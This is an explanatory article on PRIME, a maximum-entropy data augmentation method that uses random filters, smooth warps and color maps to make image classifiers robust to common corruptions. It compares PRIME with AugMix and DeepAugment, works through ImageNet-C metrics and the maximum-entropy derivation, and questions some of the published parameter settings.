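# PRIME and Fourier-basis noise: random spectral, spatial and color transformations for robust image classifiers

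## What problem are these augmentations meant to solve?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Engineers train it on labelled photographs and then measure how often it categorizes new ones correctly. PRIME ("PRImitives of Maximum Entropy"), introduced by Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), aims to help classifiers cope better with common corruptions, which are degradations such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG artefacts that leave the subject of an image recognizable. It is a method of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images that keep their labels. PRIME makes these copies by applying random filters, smooth warps and color changes.

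Standard classifiers struggle with most such degradations, though people cope with them easily. ImageNet contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Modas and colleagues list a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) with ordinary training at 76.1% correct on ImageNet's clean test images. It gets about 39% on corrupted versions of the same images.

### Why accurate classifiers fail

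*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers perhaps the simplest explanation, which is that nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to be robust. Photographs contain many patterns that correlate with the label, including colors, textures, outlines and faint fine detail that people never notice. A network can use any of them to score well on clean test images, and training doesn't favor the ones that would still be visible through a dirty lens. The paper cites an artificial case in which earlier researchers encoded the label of each handwritten digit in the location of a single pixel. A network can classify every image correctly by finding that pixel, but it fails once the pixel is removed.

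The same thing can happen with real photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% when the filter left only simple globs of color, and reached 50% when it left only fine detail that people can barely see. Images therefore contain useful information that people don't notice, and some of it is fragile.

Researchers are less certain which fragile patterns matter most. Many have pointed to texture, because networks can classify well from local texture, and weather and compression easily distort it. But *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale tests from 2024 that contradicted several explanations based on a single bias of the network.

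Another way to sort the patterns is by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or color changes across an image. A smooth evening sky has low spatial frequency because it fades gradually, while film grain, which jumps between light and dark from one pixel to the next, has high frequency. Any digital image is a sum of regular waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the slowest horizontal wave goes from light to dark and back once across the full width, and the fastest alternates with every pixel and completes 16 cycles. A Fourier spectrum charts the strength of each wave, usually with low frequencies in the middle and high ones toward the edges.

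Natural photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, which represent gradual changes across the image. Yin and colleagues computed the frequency spectrum of the change that each corruption makes to an image. Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by an independent random amount, spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many blurs remove or change fine detail, while fog and changes of contrast act mainly at low frequencies.

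This helps explain why a remedy for one corruption can make another worse. Training on images with added Gaussian noise improves accuracy on noise and many blurs but lowers it on fog and contrast. Adversarial training, in which the training images carry small changes computed to fool the network, also lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues cite a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, whose accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption fell from 85.66% to 55.29% under adversarial training. They think both methods make a network rely less on high-frequency information and more on low-frequency information, which fog disturbs.

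Another weakness of training on the corruptions themselves is that networks tend to memorize the particular distortion they train on. Earlier experiments reviewed in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) found that training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with other kinds, or even with the same blur at a different setting. Nobody can list every possible corruption in advance, so researchers have looked for training images varied enough to help with ones absent from training.

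### How researchers measure corruption robustness

The standard test comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of algorithmically generated corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
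| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted pane, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing toward the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice crystals on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a low-resolution image, lossy compression |

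ImageNet-C applies each of 15 corruptions at five severities, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image. For example, each picture gets a different fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions and severities to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on them need much less compute.

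The test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data, so training on the 15 test corruptions would make the result misleading. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage this and ask anyone who does it to say so. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The rule does not clearly cover augmentations that use a different algorithm from a test corruption but produce very similar images.

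Two scores are in common use. Corruption accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over all 15 corruptions and all five severities. Mean corruption error, or mCE, weighs the corruptions differently. Some are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each corruption by the errors of a reference network on the same corruption. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate of the network on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

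$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

and mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and the reference network scores 100 by construction.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Modas and colleagues use their ordinarily trained network as the reference. It misclassifies 69.1% of images with Gaussian noise. The same network trained with AugMix, an earlier augmentation method, misclassifies 54.8%, so its corruption error is 54.8 / 69.1 = 0.79, or 79%. For brightness, a much easier corruption, the errors are 21.4% and 19.3%, and the ratio is 0.90. Averaging all 15 ratios gives an mCE of 79.1. This score is relative to the reference network; the AugMix network's average error on the corrupted images is 39.3%. A gain of two percentage points changes mCE much more on an easy corruption than on a hard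 one, so two methods can be close on either mCE or average error and further apart on the other.

mCE values from different tables can be hard to compare because the reference model varies. On full ImageNet the usual reference is AlexNet, a network from 2012, against which Hendrycks and Dietterich give the ordinary ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7. On the CIFAR sets, researchers generally don't divide by a reference model's error, so mCE is just the average error. Modas and colleagues describe their full-ImageNet values as relative to the standard model, but this is probably a mistake. They list that model at 76.7, which matches the AlexNet-based figure, whereas a model measured against itself would score 100. Values can differ even when the reference is the same. Hendrycks and colleagues report 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so comparisons within one table are safer.

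Better networks alone have not solved the problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher accuracy overall. The number of errors that corruption added to those on clean images had hardly changed. More recent training recipes and designs do help. Yang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe at 80.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 66.5, and the larger and newer ConvNeXt-base at 84.0% and 53.6. But ConvNeXt-base still makes more than half as many errors as AlexNet on a typical corruption.

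### AugMix and DeepAugment

PRIME's two main rivals both add variety to the training images, and they get it from very different places.

AugMix starts from ordinary image operations, of which Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) count nine in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*. Five move pixels: rotation, and shearing and shifting along either axis. Four change pixel values: equalizing the brightness histogram, posterizing (reducing the number of color levels), solarizing (inverting the bright pixels) and adjusting contrast automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations, such as brightness and sharpness changes, that overlapped with the ImageNet-C corruptions, and used no noise or blur.

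For each training image $x$, AugMix builds three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations applied one after another. It then blends the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one, and blends that mixture with the original image using another random weight $m$ between zero and one:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% from the three chains. Several short chains are averaged with the original because this adds variety while keeping the image recognizable. A long chain of operations also adds variety, but it soon wrecks the image.

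The other half of AugMix is a training penalty, the JSD loss, named after the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The network sees the clean image and two different AugMix versions of it, and returns a set of class probabilities for each. Call these $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their average $M$. The penalty is

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(KL[p_0\|M] + KL[p_1\|M] + KL[p_2\|M]\right)$$

where $KL$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the three predictions agree, the penalty is zero. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image but 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered ones, with "dog" as the only alternative, the penalty is about 0.14. Training minimizes the usual classification loss on the clean image plus a multiple of this penalty. The altered copies thus teach the network to give a consistent answer, and the label enters only through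 the clean image.

DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), creates varied distortions by passing each training image through an image-to-image neural network while altering the network's weights or internal signals. It picks the alterations at random from a hand-written list, which includes setting values to zero, flipping their sign, transposing them and convolving them. The output shows the same scene with odd distortions of color and texture that would be hard to write down as a formula. Hendrycks and colleagues used two networks, CAE, which compresses and rebuilds images, and EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution ones. Each produces one distorted copy of the whole dataset, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean images. Researchers often combine DeepAugment with AugMix.

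### The complaint and the claim

Modas and colleagues object that pipelines of this kind have grown by adding one component after another, with many design choices that have no clear rationale. When a pipeline scores well, it is hard to tell which component is responsible. Some pipelines also need too much computation for large datasets, or are tailored to particular datasets.

The objection is only partly fair to AugMix, because Hendrycks and colleagues did test its components separately. On CIFAR-10-C, a network with standard training had an error of 26.9%. Random chains of operations reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the JSD loss to those chains reduced it to 14.7%. Blending without the JSD loss gave 13.1%, and the full method 11.2%. These results separate the contributions of variety, blending and consistency quite well, although they don't explain why these nine operations should be the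 right ones. The objection applies better to DeepAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues call the choice of CAE and EDSR arbitrary and report that the approach also works with untrained, randomly generated networks. If so, the benefit of the images cannot depend on what CAE and EDSR learned, and the long list of ways to damage the networks does little to explain what it does depend on.

PRIME chains and blends transformations at random, as AugMix does, but replaces AugMix's nine standard operations with three families of random transformation: filters, warps and color maps. A couple of parameters control each family. Modas and colleagues claim that this is enough to outperform AugMix and DeepAugment on corrupted images, and that the method's simplicity makes it possible to see why. A higher score on ImageNet-C would support only part of that claim. The gains would also have to extend to corruptions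 unlike the 15 in ImageNet-C, and the method would have to avoid losing too much accuracy on clean images or requiring too much computation and tuning.

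## How do the three transformations work, and in what sense are they of maximum entropy?

PRIME's filters, warps and color maps each add a random change to the original image. PRIME builds this change from coefficients that it draws afresh each time from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero. Modas and colleagues call each of these elementary transformations a primitive and give it two parameters. The strength, σ², is the variance of the coefficients. A larger value makes bigger changes more likely, and zero leaves the image unchanged. The smoothness, K, is the size of the filter or the highest frequency in the warp or color map.

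In the formulas below, an image is a function $x$ that gives a color for each position $r$. Positions run from 0 to 1 along each side of the image, and red, green and blue values run from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

### Random filters

The spectral primitive replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbors:

$$\omega(x)(r) = \big(x * (\delta + \omega')\big)(r)$$

The star stands for convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The identity filter $\delta$ has a weight of 1 at its center and 0 elsewhere, so on its own it returns the image unchanged. The random part, $\omega'$, is a K×K grid whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_\omega^2$.

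Suppose K is 3 and a fairly weak draw gives

$$\omega' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.10 & -0.10 \\ 0.05 & -0.20 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & -0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the identity filter raises the center weight from -0.20 to 0.80, and the nine weights then sum to 1.20. In a flat patch, all nine pixels have the same value, so a grey of 0.50 becomes 0.60. In a fine checkerboard, where neighboring pixels alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker, the center and corners share one tone and have a combined weight of 0.90. The four side neighbors have the other tone and a combined weight of 0.30. The filter therefore multiplies the checkerboard's contrast by 0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60.

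This filter brightens smooth areas by 20% and removes 40% of the finest detail. Another draw might darken and sharpen the picture. A filter multiplies each wave in the image's Fourier spectrum by a separate factor, which is why Modas and colleagues call the primitive spectral. Random weights make these factors random. With a 3×3 filter, the factor changes gradually from one frequency to the next, but with a larger filter it can differ sharply between similar frequencies.

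Modas and colleagues set K to 3 and the maximum $\sigma_\omega$ to 4 for both CIFAR and ImageNet. 5×5 or 7×7 filters can also be used on ImageNet, but slight changes in strength may then make the images unrecognizable.

That value of 4 is hard to reconcile with the formula. The sum S of nine independent weights, each with standard deviation 4, has a standard deviation of 3 × 4 = 12. A flat grey patch of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × (1 + S), which stays between black and white only if S lies between -1 and 1. At full strength this happens for about 7% of filters, and the rest would push the patch past black or past white in about equal numbers. PRIME draws $\sigma_\omega$ at random between 0 and 4, so many filters are weaker, but about three quarters of all filters would still saturate the patch. Modas and colleagues write that the identity filter keeps the output close to the original. It can do that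 when $\sigma_\omega$ is well below 1, but at 4 a typical random weight is several times larger than the identity's single weight of 1.

Some rescaling or clipping would explain how the published examples stay recognizable, but no such step appears in the descriptions of the method, including the supplement's account of the settings and the front page of Modas and colleagues' code repository. *StochasticConvolution*, a reimplementation in the image augmentation library Albumentations, cites PRIME's filter code as its model and multiplies the random weights by strength/K. With K at 3 and a strength of 4, each weight would have a standard deviation of 1.33, and the sum of the weights would have a standard deviation of 4. By the same calculation as before, about half of the filters would still saturate a mid-grey patch.

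It is unclear whether the division by K comes from PRIME or was added by Albumentations. The supplement's derivation gives each weight a variance of $\sigma_\omega^2$, with no division. The warning about larger filters also fits undivided weights, because the standard deviation of their sum grows with K, whereas the division keeps it constant. According to Albumentations' documentation, the weights are neither normalized nor shifted to average zero, so a filter can change the overall brightness. Its default strengths range from 0 to 1, far below PRIME's stated maximum. Anyone reimplementing PRIME from the paper alone should check that maximum against the code.

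### Smooth warps

The spatial primitive leaves colors alone and moves them around. Each position in the new image takes its color from a slightly displaced position in the old one:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x\big(r + \tau'(r)\big)$$

The displacement $\tau'$ is a sum of waves,

$$\tau'(r) = \sum_{i,j \ge 1} \beta_{i,j}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\,\sin(\pi j r_2), \qquad \beta_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{i^2+j^2}\right)$$

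where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and $i$ and $j$ count the half-waves that fit across the picture in each direction. The sum leaves out every wave for which $i^2+j^2$ exceeds $K_\tau^2$. Horizontal and vertical displacements each have their own sum with separate random coefficients. Every sine is zero where a coordinate is 0 or 1, so the picture's border stays fixed.

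For an image 224 pixels wide, keeping only the slowest wave, $i = j = 1$, with a horizontal coefficient of 0.01 gives a displacement of 0.01 × 224 = 2.24 pixels at the center, where both sines equal 1. The new center pixel takes its color from a point 2.24 pixels to the right. That point falls between pixels, so the program interpolates, for example with 76% of the pixel two places away and 24% of the pixel three places away. The displacement is 1.12 pixels a quarter of the way in from the left and top edges, where the product of the sines is 0.5, and zero at the border. As a result, the content bulges gently to the left.

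Faster waves get smaller coefficients, because a fast wave can fold the image over itself even when it moves each pixel only a little. If two neighboring points move toward each other by more than the gap between them, they swap places. Folding therefore depends on how steeply the displacement changes from place to place. For $i = j = 10$ the variance is $\sigma_\tau^2/200$, against $\sigma_\tau^2/2$ for the slowest wave, so the typical displacement is ten times smaller. The wave also oscillates ten times faster, so it stretches the image locally about as much as the slowest wave does.

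Modas and colleagues took this construction from *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021), which designed it to measure trained networks. A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible deformation. Petrini and colleagues divided the change in a network's output under such a deformation by the change under random noise that alters the pixels by the same total amount. This ratio was close to 1 before training, and in modern networks it fell to between about 0.01 and 0.1 during training. Across 15 network designs trained for CIFAR-10, the logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test error.

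They suggested adding the warps to standard data augmentation, but did not test whether training on them helps with corrupted images. Their result gives some reason to expect little from the warps, since good networks already learn much of this stability from ordinary training. This may partly explain why the warps add the least accuracy of the three primitives when PRIME uses one at a time.

Petrini and colleagues also worked out which strengths are usable. Their symbol $T$, which they call a temperature, corresponds to PRIME's $\sigma_\tau^2$, and $c$ is the highest frequency, PRIME's $K_\tau$. For an image $n$ pixels wide, the warp should move a typical pixel by at least half a pixel, because otherwise the result depends mostly on the method of interpolation. It should also be weak enough to avoid folding. For large $c$ the two conditions are approximately

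$$T > \frac{1}{\pi n^2 \ln c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \ll \frac{8}{\pi^3 c^2}$$

On 32-pixel images with $c = 3$, the limits are about 0.0003 and 0.03, which is a wide range. Petrini and colleagues used cut-offs of 3, 5 and 15 in their measurements on small images and 3, 10 and 30 on ImageNet.

PRIME's published cut-offs are far higher, 100 for CIFAR and 500 for ImageNet, although Modas and colleagues describe them as following Petrini and colleagues' ranges. With $n = 32$ and $c = 100$, the formulas give a lower limit of 0.00007 and an upper limit of 0.00003, so no strength satisfies both. With $n = 224$ and $c = 500$, the two limits almost coincide at about one millionth, but the strength ought to be far below the upper limit. Petrini and colleagues also cap $i$ and $j$ at the number of pixels per side, because a pixel grid can't represent faster waves. On a 32-pixel image, the fastest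 permitted wave has $i^2 + j^2 = 2{,}048$, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 45, so a cut-off of 100 excludes nothing.

The published values alone therefore can't produce the smoothing. The code may use them as maximums and usually pick lower cut-offs, but the supplement doesn't explain this. It does state that PRIME, following Petrini and colleagues' code, draws the strength at random between the lower and upper limits rather than setting it by hand.

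### Color maps

The color primitive changes each pixel according to the pixel's own value, wherever it is in the picture:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K_\gamma} \beta_n \odot \sin\big(\pi n\, x(r)\big), \qquad \beta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\gamma^2 I_3)$$

Each $\beta_n$ holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel's sine by that channel's number. $I_3$ indicates that the three numbers are independent and have equal variance. The sines are zero at values of 0 and 1, so pure black and pure white don't change. The term with $n = 0$ is always zero.

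At low $n$, the color transformation works like the tone curve in photo-editing software. With $n = 2$ and a coefficient of 0.05, a dark value of 0.25 rises to 0.30 and a bright value of 0.75 falls to 0.70, which lowers the contrast. Because the channels have different coefficients, the image also gains a color cast that varies with brightness.

At high $n$ the map produces something close to noise. Ordinary digital images store each channel as a level from 0 to 255, so neighboring levels differ by 1/255. At $n = 128$, one step moves the sine forward by 128π/255, almost exactly a quarter of a cycle. A brightness change of four levels, too small to notice, therefore takes the sine through about a whole cycle. With a coefficient of 0.05, five neighboring levels change as follows.

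| Original level | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the sine | 0.58 | 0.81 | -0.59 | -0.81 | 0.60 |
| New level | 107 | 111 | 95 | 93 | 112 |

A gradient that rose by one level at a time now jumps by up to 19 levels. A clear sky in a photograph contains many small fluctuations of this kind, which the map turns into visible grain. This grain differs from the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C because the color map is fixed for each picture. Pixels with the same value always get the same new value, so a perfectly uniform area stays uniform, whereas added noise would speckle it.

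Modas and colleagues define a maximum-entropy version of additive noise but leave it out of PRIME because most corruption benchmarks don't allow additive noise in training. The color map follows the letter of that rule but still trains the network on grainy images, which matters when interpreting PRIME's scores on the noise corruptions.

PRIME sets $K_\gamma$ to 500 on ImageNet and reports that values of around that size were needed to produce a wide range of distortions. Adding 500 sine waves to every pixel takes a lot of memory, so PRIME uses a random band of 20 consecutive frequencies each time. For about three quarters of the frequencies up to 500, neighboring grey levels are at least an eighth of a cycle apart, so most bands create some grain. The range is partly redundant, however, because when an image has exactly 256 levels, the waves for $n$ and $510 - n$ have the same values apart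 from their sign. A frequency of 500 therefore duplicates a frequency of 10. Frequencies above 255 add something new only if an earlier filter or warp has created values between the stored levels.

The color map is much milder on CIFAR, where $K_\gamma$ is 10 and the maximum $\sigma_\gamma$ is 0.01, against 0.05 on ImageNet. At full strength, the ten CIFAR waves change a typical value by about 0.02, or 6 levels out of 255, while the 20 waves in an ImageNet band change it by about 0.16, or 40 levels. The CIFAR map is also always a smooth tone curve, because its frequencies go no higher than 10 and so each wave's phase changes by at most about 7 degrees between neighboring levels. The grain in the table above therefore can't explain any gain PRIME makes against noise on CIFAR.

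The full settings, from the supplement by Modas and colleagues, are these.

| Primitive | Smoothness K, CIFAR | Smoothness K, ImageNet | Maximum σ, CIFAR | Maximum σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Warp | 100 | 500 | Upper limit from Petrini and colleagues | Upper limit from Petrini and colleagues |
| Color map | 10, all used | 500, in bands of 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

For filters and color maps, PRIME draws σ uniformly between zero and the maximum each time it applies one, so a batch of training images includes both weak and strong changes.

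### Why the coefficients are Gaussian

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a coefficient $c$ with probability density $p(c)$, the entropy is $H = -\int p \ln p \, dc$. Under the maximum-entropy principle, a modeler who knows only a few facts about a random quantity chooses the highest-entropy distribution consistent with those facts. Any other choice would favor some outcomes for no stated reason. Modas and colleagues use the principle to make their transformations as diverse as possible within set limits. They also cite theoretical bounds on how well a trained model generalizes as support for the principle, but they don't derive a bound for PRIME.

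The main limit is a fixed average strength. Suppose a transformation has coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and measures its strength by a weighted sum of their squares, $\sum_k a_k c_k^2$, with positive constants $a_k$. The problem is to find the density $p$ with the highest entropy whose average strength equals some fixed number $E$. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and look for the point where small changes in $p$ make no difference to

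$$-\int p \ln p \;-\; \lambda_0\left(\int p - 1\right) \;-\; \lambda\left(\int p \sum_k a_k c_k^2 - E\right)$$

The first constraint makes the probabilities add up to one and the second fixes the average strength. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $-\ln p - 1 - \lambda_0 - \lambda \sum_k a_k c_k^2 = 0$, and therefore

$$p \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_k a_k c_k^2\right) = \prod_k \exp\left(-\lambda a_k c_k^2\right)$$

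Each factor is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/(2\lambda a_k)$. Because the density is a product, the coefficients are independent. Entropy is a concave function of $p$, so this solution maximizes it. $E$ determines $\lambda$.

The filter is the simplest case. Modas and colleagues fix the average sum of its squared weights at $K_\omega^2\sigma_\omega^2$. The constants $a_k$ then all equal 1, and every weight has the same variance, $\sigma_\omega^2$.

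For the warps, Petrini and colleagues measure strength by how steeply the displacement changes, averaged over the picture:

$$\|\nabla\tau\|^2 = \int \left( (\nabla\tau_u)^2 + (\nabla\tau_v)^2 \right) du\, dv$$

Here $\tau_u$ and $\tau_v$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements, and $\nabla$ denotes their rate of change across the picture. Requiring zero displacement at the border leaves only sine waves. Differentiating a wave with $i$ and $j$ half-waves brings out factors of $\pi i$ and $\pi j$, and the cross terms between different waves integrate to zero, so the strength becomes

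$$\|\nabla\tau\|^2 = \frac{\pi^2}{4}\sum_{i,j}\left(C_{ij}^2 + D_{ij}^2\right)\left(i^2 + j^2\right)$$

where $C_{ij}$ and $D_{ij}$ are the horizontal and vertical coefficients. This is again a weighted sum of squares, with $a = \pi^2(i^2+j^2)/4$. The general result then makes the coefficients Gaussian with variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$, where $T = 2/(\pi^2\lambda)$. Petrini and colleagues reach the same answer through the equipartition theorem of statistical physics, by which every independent quadratic term in the energy of a system at a given temperature has the same average energy. In the warps, every wave contributes the same average amount of stretching, and raising the temperature stretches the picture more.

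### How much the principle decides

The derivation is sound, but the distributions have maximum entropy only given choices that Modas and colleagues had already made. They described the transformations with filters and sine waves, and measured strength by squared coefficients. With different choices, the same principle would have led to different distributions.

If the limit were on the largest size a weight may have, the distribution would be uniform, with every value up to the limit equally likely. A limit on the average absolute size would give a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For one weight with variance 1, a Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42, a Laplace distribution 1.35 and a uniform distribution 1.24. These differences are modest, and switching from one distribution to another might have no noticeable effect on a network.

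The maximum-entropy distribution also depends on the coordinates used to describe a transformation. For example, a transformation might multiply brightness by a random gain. If we describe it by the gain minus 1 and fix the mean square, the maximum-entropy distribution is a Gaussian centered on a gain of 1, so doubling the brightness is exactly as likely as turning the picture black. If we use the logarithm of the gain instead and fix its mean square, doubling is as likely as halving, and a black picture never occurs. PRIME's filters follow the first kind of distribution, and their gains can even be negative.

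The constraint on the filters is also an imperfect stand-in for what Modas and colleagues wanted to control. They define strength as the mean squared change in the image, but what they hold fixed is the mean squared size of the filter. An inequality connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega' * x\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|x\|_1^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega'\|_2^2$$

The left side is the average squared change in the image, and $\|x\|_1$ on the right is the sum of all pixel values. Limiting the filter therefore limits the change, but very loosely. For a uniformly grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, the bound is about 50,000 times larger than the change that PRIME's independent weights produce.

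Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so filter weights that all have the same sign change the image much more than weights that cancel one another. If the constraint fixed the total change in the image itself, the maximum-entropy filters would therefore mostly have random weights that nearly cancel. They would roughly preserve the brightness of smooth areas and put more of the randomness into fine detail. PRIME's filters instead produce large swings in brightness, which cause the saturation problem described above. Those swings may well be useful, since ImageNet-C includes changes of brightness and contrast, but they result from a convenient choice of constraint.

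Modas and colleagues' supplement proposes to derive the color map by the same steps as the warps, with black and white held fixed. Those steps penalize steepness, so the variance of each coefficient would fall with frequency $n$ as $1/n^2$. At $n = 128$ and $\sigma_\gamma = 0.05$, the typical coefficient would be 0.0004, a tenth of one grey level, and the grain would vanish. They found that maps weighted in this way were too smooth and almost imperceptible, so they dropped the weighting and gave every frequency the same variance.

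The color map PRIME uses still has maximum entropy, but under a different constraint. The mean squared change in color, $\int_0^1 (\gamma(x) - x)^2 dx$, equals half the sum of the squared coefficients. If its average is fixed, entropy is highest when every coefficient has the same variance. PRIME therefore constrains the steepness of the spatial warps and the size of the color changes. Both choices are sensible, because steep warps tear images and gentle color maps have no visible effect. But the maximum entropy principle can justify either constraint, so it can't explain why PRIME's color map produces grain.

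Modas and colleagues also set the strengths of the filters and color maps, the parameters with the most visible effect, by eye. They reasoned that no simple formula measures whether an image has kept its meaning, so they looked for the heaviest distortion that left the subject recognizable. This criterion fits the definition of a common corruption reasonably well, but the strengths it produced were not always the best for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy peaked at about a fifth of the chosen strengths.

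Drawing σ at random moves PRIME further from the derivation. The coefficients are Gaussian for any fixed σ, but across all values of σ their distribution has more very small and very large coefficients than a Gaussian with the same variance, and therefore lower entropy. This does no obvious harm and probably helps, since it exposes the network to both faint and heavy distortions. Modas and colleagues claim maximum entropy only within each primitive and say that the effect of mixing on the overall range of images is harder to quantify. Even within a primitive, the entropy is that of the coefficients, not of the transformed images. For example, if clipping turns a patch black under many different filters, the differences between those filters are lost in that patch.

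A direct test of the maximum-entropy principle would replace PRIME's Gaussian coefficients with others of the same variance, such as uniform ones, keep everything else the same, and compare the trained networks. Modas and colleagues' ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, vary the choice of primitives, the mixing and the strength, but not the Gaussian distribution. The comparison with AugMix can't isolate the effect of that distribution either, because PRIME's filters and color maps also change images in different ways from rotation and posterizing. If PRIME does better, the difference may come entirely from the kinds of transformation it uses.

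## How are the transformations combined, and what does each contribute?

PRIME makes three altered versions of each photograph, usually by applying several filters, warps or color maps for each version, and averages them with the original. The design is similar to AugMix's but gives the original less weight.

### One image through the algorithm

The procedure starts with four copies of a training image and leaves one of them alone. Each of the other three goes through a chain of three steps. At every step the program picks a filter, a warp, a color map or the identity, which does nothing, each with probability 1/4. Finally, it averages the four copies pixel by pixel:

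$$\tilde{x} = \lambda_0\,x + \lambda_1\,\tilde{x}_1 + \lambda_2\,\tilde{x}_2 + \lambda_3\,\tilde{x}_3$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_3$ are the outputs of the three chains, and the weights $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_3$ are random positive numbers that add up to one.

One run of the algorithm might start with a photograph of a dark lighthouse against a flat grey sky with a value of 0.50.

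| Copy | Steps drawn | Value of the sky | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chain 1 | Filter, identity, color map | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Chain 2 | Warp, warp, identity | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chain 3 | Identity, identity, filter | 0.80 | 0.10 |

In chain 1, a filter whose weights sum to 1.20 raises the sky from 0.50 to 0.60. A gentle color map ($n = 2$, coefficient 0.05) then lowers it to 0.57. If the color map had come first, the sky would have ended at 0.60, because this map does not change a value of exactly 0.50.

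Suppose the warps in chain 2 move the left edge of the tower two pixels to the left. They can't change the sky, because it is flat. The filter in chain 3 has weights that sum to 1.60, so it brightens the sky to 0.80.

The sky's brightness in the final image is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.80, or about 0.54. Chain 3 alone would brighten the sky by 60%, but the blend brightens it by only about 9%. Next to the tower, a strip two pixels wide is roughly 40% tower and 60% sky, so the edge looks soft.

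### How much of the original remains

Each of a chain's three steps has a 1/4 chance of being the identity, so the number of real transformations varies. A chain applies none with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, one with probability 9/64, and two or three with probability 27/64 each, for an average of 2.25. All three chains consist only of identities in about one in 262,000 images. About 78% of training images receive at least one filter, one warp and one color map across their nine steps.

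The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, so every set of positive weights that adds up to one is equally likely. This is equivalent to cutting a stick of length 1 at three random points and using the lengths of the four pieces as weights. If the original image gets the first piece, its weight averages 1/4 and exceeds 1/2 only when all three cuts land in the second half of the stick, which happens with probability 1/8.

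AugMix gives the original image more weight than PRIME does, because it draws that weight separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight averages 1/2 in AugMix and exceeds 0.9 in 10% of its images, compared with 0.1% of PRIME images.

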